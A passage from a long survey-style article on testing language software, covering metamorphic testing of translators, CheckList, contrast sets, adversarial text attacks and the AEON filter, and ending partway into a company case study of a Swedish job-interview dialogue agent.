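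The TransRepair researchers started with 2,001 English sentences from news commentary and altered them to produce 4,692 new ones. In a random sample of 400, all but three were valid tests; one of the three had turned "a kind spirit" into "a sort spirit". The researchers then inspected 298 translations from each of two systems, Google Translate and a transformer they had trained. They found that 107 (36%) of Google's and 140 (47%) of the transformer's were inconsistent with the translation of the original sentence. Depending on the similarity measure, 77% to 81% of TransRepair's reports on Google and 88% to 91% of those on the transformer were right. Because the sample was random, the overall rates of inconsistency provide a baseline for these figures, which SIT's figures lack. A TransRepair report on Google was about twice as likely to be right as one made at random.

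To repair a translation, TransRepair generates up to 16 variants of the sentence and translates them all. It picks the translation to which the system assigns the highest probability or, if the system doesn't output probabilities, the one most similar to the others. Then it puts the translation of the original word back. For instance, it can take a good translation of the sentence about male students and change only the subject to translate the sentence about female students.

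This method removed about 28% of the reported inconsistencies in Google Translate and 19% in the transformer without using probabilities. Using them raised the transformer figure to 30%. When the researchers inspected the changed translations, they found that consistency had improved in 87% of pairs, but only 27% of the translations had become more acceptable and 8% had become less so.

He and colleagues tried the more usual remedy of further training. They corrected 105 faulty translations that SIT had found in their own small translator, and trained it on the corrections. It then translated all 105 sentences correctly, as expected, and its BLEU score on other sentences rose by 0.13, a tiny amount on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

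### Pathological invariance

SIT and TransRepair look for translations that change too much. *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance*, which Gupta, He and colleagues presented at FSE in 2020, introduced PatInv, a tool that automatically finds pairs of sentences with different meanings but the same translation. Zheng and colleagues had already mentioned one such pair, "A is worse than B" and "B is worse than A", which Google Translate translated identically.

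PatInv uses BERT to replace a word in a sentence with one of a different meaning, using online dictionaries to discard synonyms. Another version deletes a word or phrase instead. PatInv reports the pair of sentences if their translations match character for character. This comparison is the simplest oracle of the group because it needs no parser or threshold for the translations.

PatInv changed "meltdown" to "development" in a sentence saying that the situation at the southern border "is now a near system wide meltdown". Google's Hindi translation was the same for both versions, and wrong for both, because it described the situation as a "nearby system".

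Gupta and colleagues translated the same 200 CNN sentences into Hindi as well as Chinese. They found 308 wrong translations by Google and 223 by Bing. On average, 56.6% of the reports were right. A stricter filter on meaning raised this to 100% but left only 28 reports.

Many false alarms arose because the replacement didn't change the meaning. For example, PatInv replaced "take us closer to our goal" with "allow us closer to our goal", so the two had the same translation. Others came from ungrammatical sentences. When PatInv produced "They leaves out", Google translated it as if the grammar were correct, which a user would want but which violates the relation.

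PatInv can also miss real errors. At the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, the Norwegian team's cooks used Google Translate to order 1,500 eggs and received 15,000. PatInv could have caught the error by replacing "1500" with "15000", but Gupta and colleagues concede that BERT might never have produced that number.

### Referentially transparent inputs

The tools described so far alter a sentence, which can spoil it. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (He, Meister and Su, 2020), the second paper from the team behind SIT, avoided this by keeping a phrase intact and changing the text around it. The name comes from programming, where an expression is referentially transparent if replacing it with its value doesn't change the program's result. Similarly, a noun phrase should have much the same translation wherever it occurs.

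Their tool, Purity, uses a parser to extract noun phrases from a sentence. It keeps those of at most ten words, at least three of which carry meaning of their own, and translates each phrase both alone and inside a longer phrase or the whole sentence. Then it counts the words in the translation of the phrase that are absent from the longer translation. For a phrase r and a longer text C(r), with T for the translator and W for the collection of words in a text, the distance is:

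dist = |W(T(r)) \ W(T(C(r)))|

The backslash means "in the first but not in the second". If the phrase's translation were "two interesting books" and the longer translation were "we watch two movies and two basketball games", the distance would be 2, because "interesting" and "books" don't appear in the longer one. Word order doesn't matter, so Purity doesn't have to locate the phrase in the longer translation. For Chinese, it counts characters instead of words.

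Bing correctly translated "a movie based on *Bad Blood*" on its own, but it translated the longer phrase "Holmes in a movie based on *Bad Blood*" to mean that Holmes's blood becomes bad, based on a movie.

From the 200 CNN sentences, Purity extracted 335 phrases and formed 620 pairs. When it reported any pair with even one missing character, it made 194 reports on Google, of which 154 (79%) were correct, and 226 on Bing, of which 177 (78%) were correct. Many reports involved the same faulty translation, so Purity found 123 distinct wrong translations from Google and 142 from Bing. When it tolerated up to two missing characters, it made 122 reports across both translators, of which 115 were correct.

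Most of the false alarms came from words with several correct translations, such as "parts" in "other parts of the world". Another occurred because the parser wrongly treated "foreign makers thanks" as a noun phrase in "by foreign makers thanks to lower costs". The method also requires a suitable phrase in each sentence, and 61 of the 200 sentences had none.

### Comparing the tools

The PatInv and Purity papers reran SIT and TransRepair on the 200 sentences, translated from English to Chinese. The table adds up their results for the politics and business sentences. The PatInv figures are for word replacement without the strict filter, and the Purity figures are for reports based on a single missing character.

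| Tool | What should hold | Right reports, Google | Right reports, Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIT | similar sentences have similar structures in translation | 67 of 103 (65%) | 68 of 102 (67%) |
| TransRepair | the rest of the translation stays the same | 67 of 106 (63%) | 46 of 74 (62%) |
| PatInv | a different meaning gets a different translation | 182 of 303 (60%) | 183 of 338 (54%) |
| Purity | a phrase has similar translations in different contexts | 154 of 194 (79%) | 177 of 226 (78%) |

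Purity did best, but the comparison isn't neutral because He, Meister and Su helped to write three of the four tools. They also had to write their own version of TransRepair, since its creators couldn't release the code. Their version accepted less similar word pairs because they couldn't reproduce the number of pairs reported in the original paper.

The two teams also disagreed about what counts as an error. Sun and colleagues counted a pair as inconsistent if a person's name appeared in different Chinese characters. When Purity reported two valid spellings of "Ruth", He and colleagues counted it as a false alarm. One team's percentages therefore can't be compared with the other's.

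SIT, TransRepair and Purity found only seven wrong translations in common for each translator. Pinjia He and colleagues took the small overlap as a sign that the tools complement each other. This is partly true because Purity is good at finding errors in phrases, while TransRepair found many that involve numbers. But each tool generates its own test inputs, and the researchers counted wrong translations rather than their causes, so two tools may have exposed the same weakness with different sentences.

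These results are out of date because Google and Microsoft kept updating their translators. By the time of the rerun, the share of SIT's reports on Google that were correct had fallen from 69.5% to 65%. Some of the updates may have been responses to the tests. *Automated Testing for Machine Translation via Constituency Invariance*, by Ji, Feng and Liu, used 600 sentences to find 2,212 errors in Bing, 1,910 in Google and 1,590 in Youdao, with about 77% of reports correct. Ji, Feng and Liu sent the errors to the companies, and by the time they submitted the paper, Google had fixed 15.4% of its errors, Bing 32.0% and Youdao 14.3%.

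Testers kept working on translation after 2021, often on narrower problems. *Evaluating Terminology Translation in Machine Translation Systems via Metamorphic Testing* (2024), for example, deals with how systems translate technical terms.

### Question answering and dialogue

By 2021, software testers were using similar methods on other language tasks. Chen and Jin presented QAAskeR, a tool for testing question-answering software, in *Testing Your Question Answering Software via Asking Recursively*. Testing such software normally requires a labelled answer for every question. QAAskeR instead asks further questions about the same fact and checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, if a system answers "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" with "Shakespeare", it should answer "Which play about a Danish prince did Shakespeare write?" with "*Hamlet*".

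QAAskeR found violations in over 80% of valid cases. This high rate calls for some caution because QAAskeR turns answers into new questions, and if a new question is ambiguous or garbled, a strange answer to it is not the fault of the software being tested. The tests are also limited by the questions the tester starts with. *Testing Question Answering Software with Context-Driven Question Generation* (2025) points out that QAAskeR can't generate a question about a sentence in the source text if no question in the original data concerns that sentence.

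*DialTest* (2021), presented at ISSTA, describes a tool for testing the part of a dialogue assistant, such as Siri or Alexa, that interprets requests. Given "Book a table for two in Boston", this part must recognise the intent, a restaurant booking, and fill the slots, here the number of people and the city. DialTest starts with labelled requests and changes their wording in ways that should leave the labels correct. It still needs labels, but one label can serve for many variants, as one steering angle did in DeepTest.

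DialTest also uses the network's probabilities to choose its variants. It calculates their Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th possible answer. With two possible answers, the value is 0.18 if the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0.5 if they are 50% each. A high value means the probability is spread across the answers, so the network may be close to a mistake. DialTest found hundreds of errors in several networks this way, and retraining the networks on its variants improved their accuracy.

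Interpreting one request is only a small part of holding a conversation. In 2024, *MORTAR*, which presents a method for testing dialogue systems built on large language models, still described testing conversations of several turns as underexplored.

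## 2019 to 2021: literature reviews count the gap

While some software testers built tools for translation and dialogue, others published four reviews of the research on testing machine learning, covering the period up to the end of 2020. Each review lists the datasets or applications in the papers it covers. These lists show roughly how much of the research dealt with text, although none of the reviews was designed to compare language with images.

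### How the reviewers found papers

Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, searched ten software engineering conferences, workshops and journals by hand and six digital libraries by keyword. They stopped at the end of January 2019 and kept 37 of the 1,654 papers they found. Twenty of the 37 date from 2018.

For *Testing Machine Learning based Systems*, Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of published research, and arXiv, a repository of preprints, on 27 February 2019. They kept 47 of 1,175 candidate papers. They then found 23 more by checking the references of those papers and later papers that cited them, for a total of 70.

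Zhang and colleagues continued their search until June 2019 and looked more widely. Only 50 of the 144 papers they collected came from keyword searches. Another 59 came from following references, and 35 came from researchers they emailed to ask what was missing.

*A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (Giray, 2020) included the most recent papers. The version that the *Journal of Systems and Software* accepted in June 2021 covers 141 studies published up to the end of 2020, 75 of them from 2020. Giray reviewed work on requirements, design, maintenance and project management as well as testing.

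### Digits, roads and text

Giray gives the clearest counts. Of the 141 studies, 93 included an experiment or a case study, and Giray sorted these 93 by application. A study can appear in more than one row.

| Application | All 93 studies | Testing and quality only |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 57 | 44 |
| Other classification | 20 | 17 |
| Autonomous driving | 13 | 9 |
| Machine learning libraries | 5 | 4 |
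| Predicting a number | 4 | 2 |
| Language processing and translation | 3 | 2 |
| Object detection | 3 | 1 |

The two language studies on testing are Sun and Zhou's work with short sentences and the WeChat translation checker by Zheng and colleagues. The third language study presents a tool that predicts how much graphics memory a network will need, which is unrelated to whether a system handles language correctly. BERT was one of the networks its developers tried.

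The count of three is too low for work on text, because Giray put sentiment classification under "other classification", with tasks such as predicting credit risk. Giray names four sentiment studies as examples, so the total is at least seven. Even if all 20 studies under "other classification" had used text, the total would be 23, well below the 57 on image classification.

Dataset use is similarly lopsided. MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, appears in 45 of the studies. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, appears in 31, ImageNet in 16 and Udacity's driving images in 11. The IMDB dataset, which Giray describes as information about films, appears in two.

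Riccio and colleagues found much the same in an earlier, smaller set of 70 papers. Of these, 21 (30%) proposed methods designed for autonomous systems, mostly cars, and another four dealt specifically with image classifiers. The review had no category for language. Only one paper was specifically about recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time while keeping a memory of what came before. These networks were the usual design for language before the transformer, but the paper's experiments used audio recordings, not text.

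Riccio and colleagues sorted the papers by dataset and counted 26 that used handwritten digits, 24 other images, 13 driving data, four text and three speech. MNIST and CIFAR-10 were again the most common datasets. About a quarter of the papers tested a whole system instead of a network on its own. Most of those systems were vehicles or driver-assistance software, and WeChat was the only language product among those the review names.

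Sherin and colleagues listed which papers used which datasets, so their figures can be regrouped by paper. Of the 21 papers with a named dataset, eleven used MNIST, five used driving images and one used text. The table compares the three reviews, with Giray's four sentiment studies counted as text.

| Review | Papers up to | Papers with data | Handwritten digits | Driving | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
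| Sherin and colleagues | January 2019 | 21 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Riccio and colleagues | February 2019 | 42 | 26 | 13 | 4 |
| Giray | December 2020 | 93 | 45 | 13 | 7 |

In each review, roughly half or more of the papers used handwritten digits, and fewer than one in ten used text. The three reviews cover overlapping periods and include many of the same papers (DeepTest is in all three), so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent samples would be.

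Zhang and colleagues seem to have found a much smaller gap. They list 15 datasets under image classification and six under natural language processing, but four of these are in the wrong category. Three of the "image" datasets are measurements of iris flowers, results from a psychology experiment, and wireless messages between vehicles and roadside equipment. One of the "language" datasets consists of failure reports from manufacturers of self-driving cars. Without these four, the count is 12 image datasets to five language datasets.

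This ratio can't be compared with the others, because it counts datasets instead of the papers that used them. MNIST counts once however many papers rely on it, so a list of datasets doesn't show how heavily the research was concentrated on a few image collections. Zhang and colleagues concluded that testing research centred on image classification, and named language processing, speech recognition and game playing as areas open for more work. They did so before Shin Yoo called for more work on language in the 2020 keynote that Borg and colleagues later cited. Yoo's work on surprise adequacy had used only images and driving data.

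### Methods that could apply to anything

Riccio and colleagues classed 39 of the 70 papers they reviewed (56%) as "domain-agnostic", meaning the method could in principle be used on any machine learning system. If that is right, a method tried on digits might also be useful for language, and the lack of language papers would matter less.

But the label describes where a method might work, whether or not anyone had tried it there. Riccio and colleagues say so, and they put DeepTest in this group even though Tian and colleagues had tested it only on networks that steer cars. A tester can compute DeepTest's neuron coverage for almost any network, but the fog it adds to images has no obvious equivalent in text. The label can also hide work on text. One of the 39 papers describes a tool by Udeshi and Chattopadhyay that generates inputs from a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences, and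 searches for inputs on which two models give different outputs. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models were text classifiers.

Of the 70 papers Riccio and colleagues reviewed, four used text datasets and three used speech datasets. At most seven of the 39 methods can therefore have been tested on either, which leaves at least 32 with no reported test on text or speech. Riccio and colleagues don't report how many of the 39 had been tried only on images.

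Some of the older papers among those 32 used financial or medical data instead of images, or ranked devices by how likely they were to fail. But the three most popular networks in the review were all image classifiers. LeNet, a small network for recognising digits, appeared in 23 papers, and the larger VGG and ResNet appeared in nine and eight. So for most of these methods, the claim that they would work on language was untested.

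### What the searches missed

Riccio and colleagues limited their database search to software engineering. In Scopus, they accepted a paper only if the name of its journal or conference contained the word "software". This cut the number of papers from 25,082 to 1,035. No paper from the NLP conferences ACL or EMNLP could pass that filter, even if the work it described closely resembled software testing.

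The reviewers could still have added such a paper later, when they followed references to papers from any venue. The final 70 include six papers from conferences on robotics and intelligent vehicles, but none from ACL or EMNLP. This suggests that software testers and vehicle researchers were citing each other's work on testing, while software testers and NLP researchers mostly were not. With only 70 papers, this is limited evidence.

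The choice of search terms may also have favoured driving. A paper had to contain either a general term such as "machine learning" or "neural network", or the word "autonomous", but no language term such as "translation" or "dialogue" was enough on its own. Riccio and colleagues later removed eight papers on autonomous systems that did not use machine learning, but they could recover translation papers the search had missed only by following references.

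Giray went further and excluded all papers from conferences and journals on artificial intelligence, machine learning or data science. The restriction also affected image research. Giray's list of studies omits DeepXplore, which Pei and colleagues had presented at a conference on operating systems.

Giray's omission of the papers on SIT, TransRepair and PatInv is more surprising, because all three appeared in 2020 in the proceedings of ICSE and FSE, which Giray searched by hand for 2017 to 2020. Giray required a paper to mention at least one challenge in engineering machine learning systems, and may have judged that these didn't. That would be a strict reading, since all three are about the difficulty of testing a translator without reference translations. Zhang and colleagues had already included TransRepair in 2019.

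Adding the three papers would raise the number of language studies under testing and quality from two to five. The total for text, including sentiment, would rise from seven to ten out of 96 studies. Image classification would still account for 57 of the 96, so the overall pattern would not change. But missing three papers is a large error in a category of only two, so precise ratios such as "22 image papers for every language paper" are unreliable.

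Reviewers who looked beyond software engineering venues found more work on language. Of the papers that Zhang and colleagues collected, 38.2% came from software engineering venues and 19.4% from artificial intelligence venues, while 22.9% were preprints. Their collection includes two studies of natural language inference missing from Giray's list.

In one of these studies, Nie and colleagues changed the meaning of sentences without changing the individual words. All seven models they tested failed to recognise simple differences in meaning. In the other, Wang and colleagues swapped the premise and the hypothesis in each pair. "A girl is in the room" implies "A person is in the room", but the reverse isn't true, so a model that understands the sentences should change its answer after the swap. If two sentences contradict each other, the answer should stay the same, because they contradict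 each other in either order.

A software tester would recognise the swap as a metamorphic relation, though the rule doesn't always hold. Wang and colleagues expected a good model to be about as accurate on neutral pairs after the swap as before. But "A person is in the room" followed by "A girl is in the room" is a neutral pair, and after the swap the first sentence implies the second, so a tester who keeps the neutral label will count a correct answer as a mistake.

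Even the broader search by Zhang and colleagues left out most of what NLP researchers do to evaluate their systems. They excluded studies that only measured a model's accuracy in the ordinary way, because that practice was well established. They also didn't try to cover all the research on adversarial examples, which they thought deserved its own survey. Both exclusions make sense for a survey of software testing, but they mean that a low count for language doesn't show that nobody was checking language systems.

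A search limited to software venues is the right way to check the claim that Borg and colleagues made in 2022, because they were writing about their own community. The counts support their claim. Giray's corrected total is about ten text studies by the end of 2020, compared with 57 on image classification, and no plausible number of overlooked papers would reverse the order.

### Small compared with what?

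A low count could still be proportionate. If researchers in general had done far less work on language than on images, software testers might simply have done the same.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether popularity could explain a different imbalance. They found 119 papers on testing supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, but only one on testing reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. They then searched Google Scholar for both terms and got about 1.6 million hits for "supervised learning" and about 2.6 million for "reinforcement learning". Since reinforcement learning had more research, popularity couldn't explain its shortage of testing papers.

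Search hits are a crude measure, since a paper can mention reinforcement learning without being about it. Even a crude comparison is useful, though, and none of the four reviews includes one for images and language. Their counts show that software testers published much less on text than on images up to 2020, but not how much they would have published on each if their effort had matched the amount of research on it or the number of people using the products.

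## 2020 to 2022: the NLP community builds its own tests

The four reviews mostly left out the conferences where NLP researchers publish. At one of these, ACL, a team led by Marco Tulio Ribeiro of Microsoft Research presented *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020). The paper introduced CheckList, a method that borrowed openly from software testing.

NLP researchers usually judged a system by its accuracy on examples held back from the training data, but such examples share the quirks of the data they come from. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs labelled "entailment" in one natural language inference dataset. A network can learn to avoid that label when the text contains "cat", and its accuracy on the held-out pairs will go up.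 Accuracy is also a single number, so it gives a developer little idea of what to fix.

### The CheckList table

CheckList organises tests in a table. Each row is a capability, a language skill that the task requires. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest starting with ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant additions, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (working out whom "he" or "she" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. Each column is one of three types of test.

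A minimum functionality test is a set of simple, labelled examples that all check one behaviour. For instance, a sentiment classifier should label "This was a good flight" as positive. These tests are modelled on unit tests, which programmers use to check one small piece of a program.

An invariance test changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the output, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline. This is a metamorphic relation in which the two outputs should be equal, but the test fails only if the label changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1.

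A directional expectation test is a metamorphic relation in which the output may change, but only in a certain way. If the tester adds "You are lame" to a tweet, the sentiment should not become more positive, and the test fails if the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1. Like other metamorphic tests, invariance and directional tests need no labels.

Writing hundreds of test sentences by hand is slow, so CheckList can generate them from templates. One template for negation is:

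I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

Suppose the tester enters "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the noun. CheckList forms all 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, from "I didn't love the food" to "I can't say I like the service". All 12 should be labeled negative, so the tester specifies the label only once. Adding the verb "enjoy" raises the total to 18.

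The tester can also leave a gap, as in "I really ___ the flight", and have it filled by RoBERTa, a language model with the same design as BERT but more training. It suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester has to sort these words, because "regret" in the template above would produce a sentence with the wrong label.

### What the tests found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial sentiment classifiers in November 2019, along with versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained on movie reviews. The table shows each model's failure rate on six of the tests, with one example from each test.

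| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" is positive or neutral | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
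| A different place name leaves the label the same | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| An added insult doesn't raise the score | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| "That is a private aircraft" is neutral | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% | 94.6% | 81.8% |

BERT and RoBERTa failed the last test largely because their training data had only positive and negative labels. They did better than the commercial models on almost all the tests that didn't require a neutral label, even though the companies recommended their own models for social media.

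BERT was 91.5% accurate on ordinary held-out sentences containing negation but had an 84.8% failure rate on late negation, which shows how much an accuracy figure can leave out. The case is weaker for RoBERTa, which was 93.9% accurate on the held-out sentences. Leaving aside neutral sentences, its highest failure rate on negation was 30.2%, on convoluted sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

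The same research models had surpassed human accuracy on a benchmark for recognising duplicate questions. Yet RoBERTa failed 98.6% of tests with pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?", which mean the same thing. It also failed every test with pairs like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?", which have different meanings.

Another BERT model answered questions about short texts. Given a text like "John is not a doctor, Mary is", it wrongly picked the man as the doctor 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time.

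The commercial models passed a simple fairness test by labelling sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues caution that passing shows only that the models weren't unfair enough to fail the test. All these results are now historical, since they concern models from 2019.

### Can other people use it?

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave CheckList to the team behind Microsoft's sentiment classifier, which already had its own tests for negation and emojis. In about five hours, the team thought of some 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many previously unknown bugs. One new test used hashtags such as "#IHateYou". The evidence is encouraging but informal, because the researchers helped write the tests and didn't count the bugs.

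In a controlled study, eighteen people with NLP experience, in three groups of six, had two hours to test BERT on identifying duplicate questions. They wrote only minimum functionality tests. The table gives the averages per person.

| | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
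| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list of capabilities. With templates, participants generated about 40 times as many cases per test but found only 0.7 more bugs per person. The groups were small, and participants rated the severity of the bugs they found themselves, although another person's ratings gave nearly identical totals.

### When has a tester done enough?

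The CheckList table resembles a test adequacy criterion. A tester could count a cell as covered once it contains a test, and try to cover all 30 combinations of capability and test type, except those that make no sense for the task. Unlike neuron coverage, which depends on what happens inside the system, this coverage score would depend on what users need from it. *Tailoring Requirements Engineering for Responsible AI* (2023) argues that CheckList's capabilities correspond to requirements, on which software engineers have long based tests.

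However, Ribeiro and colleagues didn't define a coverage score, and covering a cell would not mean much. "The food is not poor" and "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" are both minimum functionality tests of negation, so they belong in the same cell. Amazon's model failed 29.4% of tests like the first and all tests like the second. A tester who ran only the first kind would have covered the cell but missed the worse problem.

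CheckList also has no rule for when to stop adding tests. *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage* (Sekhon, Ji and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection and uses a coverage measure to cut CheckList's test suites by more than 60% on average. CheckList doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate either. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) explains that a single violation of a specification counts as a bug in ordinary software, but developers expect a trained model to make occasional mistakes. Whether a 7% failure rate on place names is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

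The rows of a CheckList table, which list capabilities, are also open-ended. *Zeno* (2023) observes that a complex task can have a practically infinite number of requirements, so even a fully covered table would cover only the capabilities the tester happened to list.

The original tool also works best in English. It can choose between "a lawyer" and "an engineer", but *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (2023) reports that it can't generate tests effectively in languages where several words in a sentence must agree with one another. Other researchers have adapted CheckList to hate speech and clinical text, according to *AutoTestForge* (2025). The method also became a baseline for new testing tools, such as the one in *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023).

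### Contrast sets, adversarial text and dynamic benchmarks

Gardner and colleagues had experts make small edits to existing test examples, usually so that the right answer changed. For instance, "We ate spaghetti with forks" becomes "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", where the last two words describe the spaghetti instead of the eating. An example and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets every version right. Across ten datasets, models scored 4.6 to 25.7 points lower on the edited examples. On the four datasets where the researchers also tested people, people's scores fell by at most 6.8 points. Software testers use a similar technique when they try the ages 17 and 18 on a program with a minimum age of 18. But creating contrast sets is not automated the way software testing is, because an expert has to write and label each edit.

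Adversarial attacks on text automatically search for a small change, often the replacement of a few words with synonyms, that makes the model change its answer. The assumption that the right answer stays the same is a metamorphic relation, and the search resembles DeepXplore's. However, attackers look for any failure, without a list of behaviours to check, so a thousand successful attacks may leave negation or the order of events untested.

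In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had people write inputs to fool a model and others verify the supposed errors. Developers could then train a better model for the next round. On four tasks, 33% to 44% of the inputs exposed a verified error. The writers were trying to cause mistakes, so these rates don't measure everyday reliability. Kiela and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs from earlier rounds, as software testers keep old tests to check that a new version hasn't broken anything. But the writers follow no plan that would show which behaviours remain untested, and human checks are expensive. An earlier dataset of this kind cost about $1.00 per example, compared with $0.50 to $0.64 for two ordinary ones.

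### Test sentences that change the meaning

Contrast sets and Dynabench rely on people to decide the right answer for each new input. Adversarial attacks and CheckList's invariance tests reuse the original input's answer for the altered input, where it is often wrong.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two popular attacks that replace words with synonyms. One of them, TextFooler, turned a review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". On a scale where 4 means agreeing that the meaning is the same, judges gave TextFooler's sentences an average of 3.28 and the other attack's 2.70. When Morris and colleagues set stricter limits on meaning and grammar, TextFooler's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The stricter limits may have excluded some valid changes, but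 such a large drop suggests that many of the earlier successes relied on sentences with altered meaning or faulty grammar. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) likewise found that most attacks often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label.

Estimates of how often attacks change a text's correct label depend on the standard used. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods and found that at least four of five annotators still chose the original label for only about 10% of the altered texts. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about nine attacks on sentiment classifiers. Participants disagreed with the original label for 28% of altered texts and 11% of unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

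In 2022 a team of software testers presented a study of the same problem at ISSTA. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, included Pinjia He, who had led the work on the translation testing tool SIT. They generated 8,000 tests with CheckList and three adversarial attacks, covering sentiment, natural language inference and duplicate questions. Models based on BERT failed 3,262 of them. The team took a random sample of 500 failures and had three people judge each one:

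- 44% were false alarms, because the right label had changed.
- 71% didn't preserve the meaning well enough.
- 57% were unnatural.
- 15% had neither problem with meaning nor naturalness.

A change in meaning doesn't always cause a false alarm. For example, a film review can be just as positive if the reviewer watched the film at the cinema instead of at home.

The paper's abstract gives 44% as the share of false alarms among all generated tests, but the sample contained only failures. Sampling only failures probably raised the figure, because an attack searches for a change that alters the model's answer, and reversing the meaning is an easy way to do that. The paper also says that only 1,435 of the 8,000 tests exposed real errors, but 1,435 is 44% of 3,262, so it is the estimated number of false alarms. The estimate for real errors is about 1,827.

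### How AEON scores a sentence

AEON, the tool that Huang and colleagues built to filter out bad tests, gives each generated sentence one score for meaning and one for naturalness. In a long sentence, a single changed word may have little effect on an overall comparison, so the meaning score gives extra weight to the words around each change:

1. AEON finds the positions where the new sentence differs from the original.
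2. A language model turns every word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context.
3. AEON compares a patch of about five words around each change with the same patch in the original. The similarity is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction.
4. It combines the lowest patch similarity, the average patch similarity and the similarity of the whole texts:

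meaning score = 0.1 · lowest + 0.2 · average + 0.7 · whole

Suppose a sentence has two changes, with patch similarities of 0.5 and 0.9, and a whole-text similarity of 0.95. The score is 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.665 = 0.855. AEON's threshold for sentiment tests is 0.87, so it rejects the sentence, although the sentence would have passed on whole-text similarity alone.

Using context helps with ambiguous words. "Charged" and "indicted" can be synonyms, but one attack changed "100% charged" to "100% indicted" in a question about an iPhone.

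AEON measures naturalness by hiding each word in turn and using BERT to estimate the probability of the original word in that position. The score is 0.6 times the lowest probability plus 0.4 times the average, so one very odd word can lower it sharply. When an attack changed "powerful" to "terrible" in a film review, the new sentence scored 0.22 for naturalness, just above the threshold of 0.21, but AEON rejected it because it scored only 0.58 for meaning.

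Huang and colleagues compared AEON's scores with the human judgements. The average correlation was 0.92 for meaning and 0.82 for naturalness. The chance that AEON ranks a good sentence above a bad one was only 0.74 for meaning and 0.63 for naturalness, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A correlation of 0.92 would normally go with a much better ranking, so the ranking figures are a safer guide for anyone filtering individual tests.

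AEON had the best average results, but on duplicate questions its ranking score for meaning was 0.63, compared with 0.76 for a method that counted how many of the most active neurons were new to the altered sentence.

Filtering with AEON reduced the share of false alarms from 44% to 26.2%, so a tester still has to discard about one report in four. The naturalness score could also remove useful tests, such as those containing typos, which real users make and CheckList deliberately includes.

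Even a perfect measure of similarity can't correct a mistaken rule about the output. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025), which adapted CheckList's capabilities to test GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, contains such a rule. In its example of a negation test, the first question is whether it would be common to find a penguin in Miami. The second question replaces "common" with "not uncommon", and the test requires the opposite answer. But "not uncommon" means fairly common, so a model that correctly answers "no" to both questions fails the test.

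## 2021 to 2022: a company tests a dialogue model

The tests for translators and sentiment classifiers mostly came from researchers looking for faults in other people's models. A company that develops its own model also has to choose which version to release, because it often trains several. In 2021 the Swedish AI consultancy NordAxon faced this choice with Emely, a conversational agent that lets newcomers to Sweden practise job interviews in Swedish. Four NordAxon developers and a product owner from the city of Helsingborg spent three months writing requirements and automated tests with four researchers from Lund University and the research institute RISE. Borg and colleagues presented the results in May 2022 at a new conference on AI engineering.

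### The system and the part under test

Emely processes each thing a user says in six steps:

1. Speech recognition turns the user's Swedish into text.
2. A set of rules looks for hate speech and toxic language. If it finds any, Emely replies "Can we please talk about something else?" and skips the remaining processing.
3. A translation system turns the text into American English.
4. A dialogue manager handles questions that need a fixed answer. For example, it answers a question about salary by saying that it's too early to discuss it.
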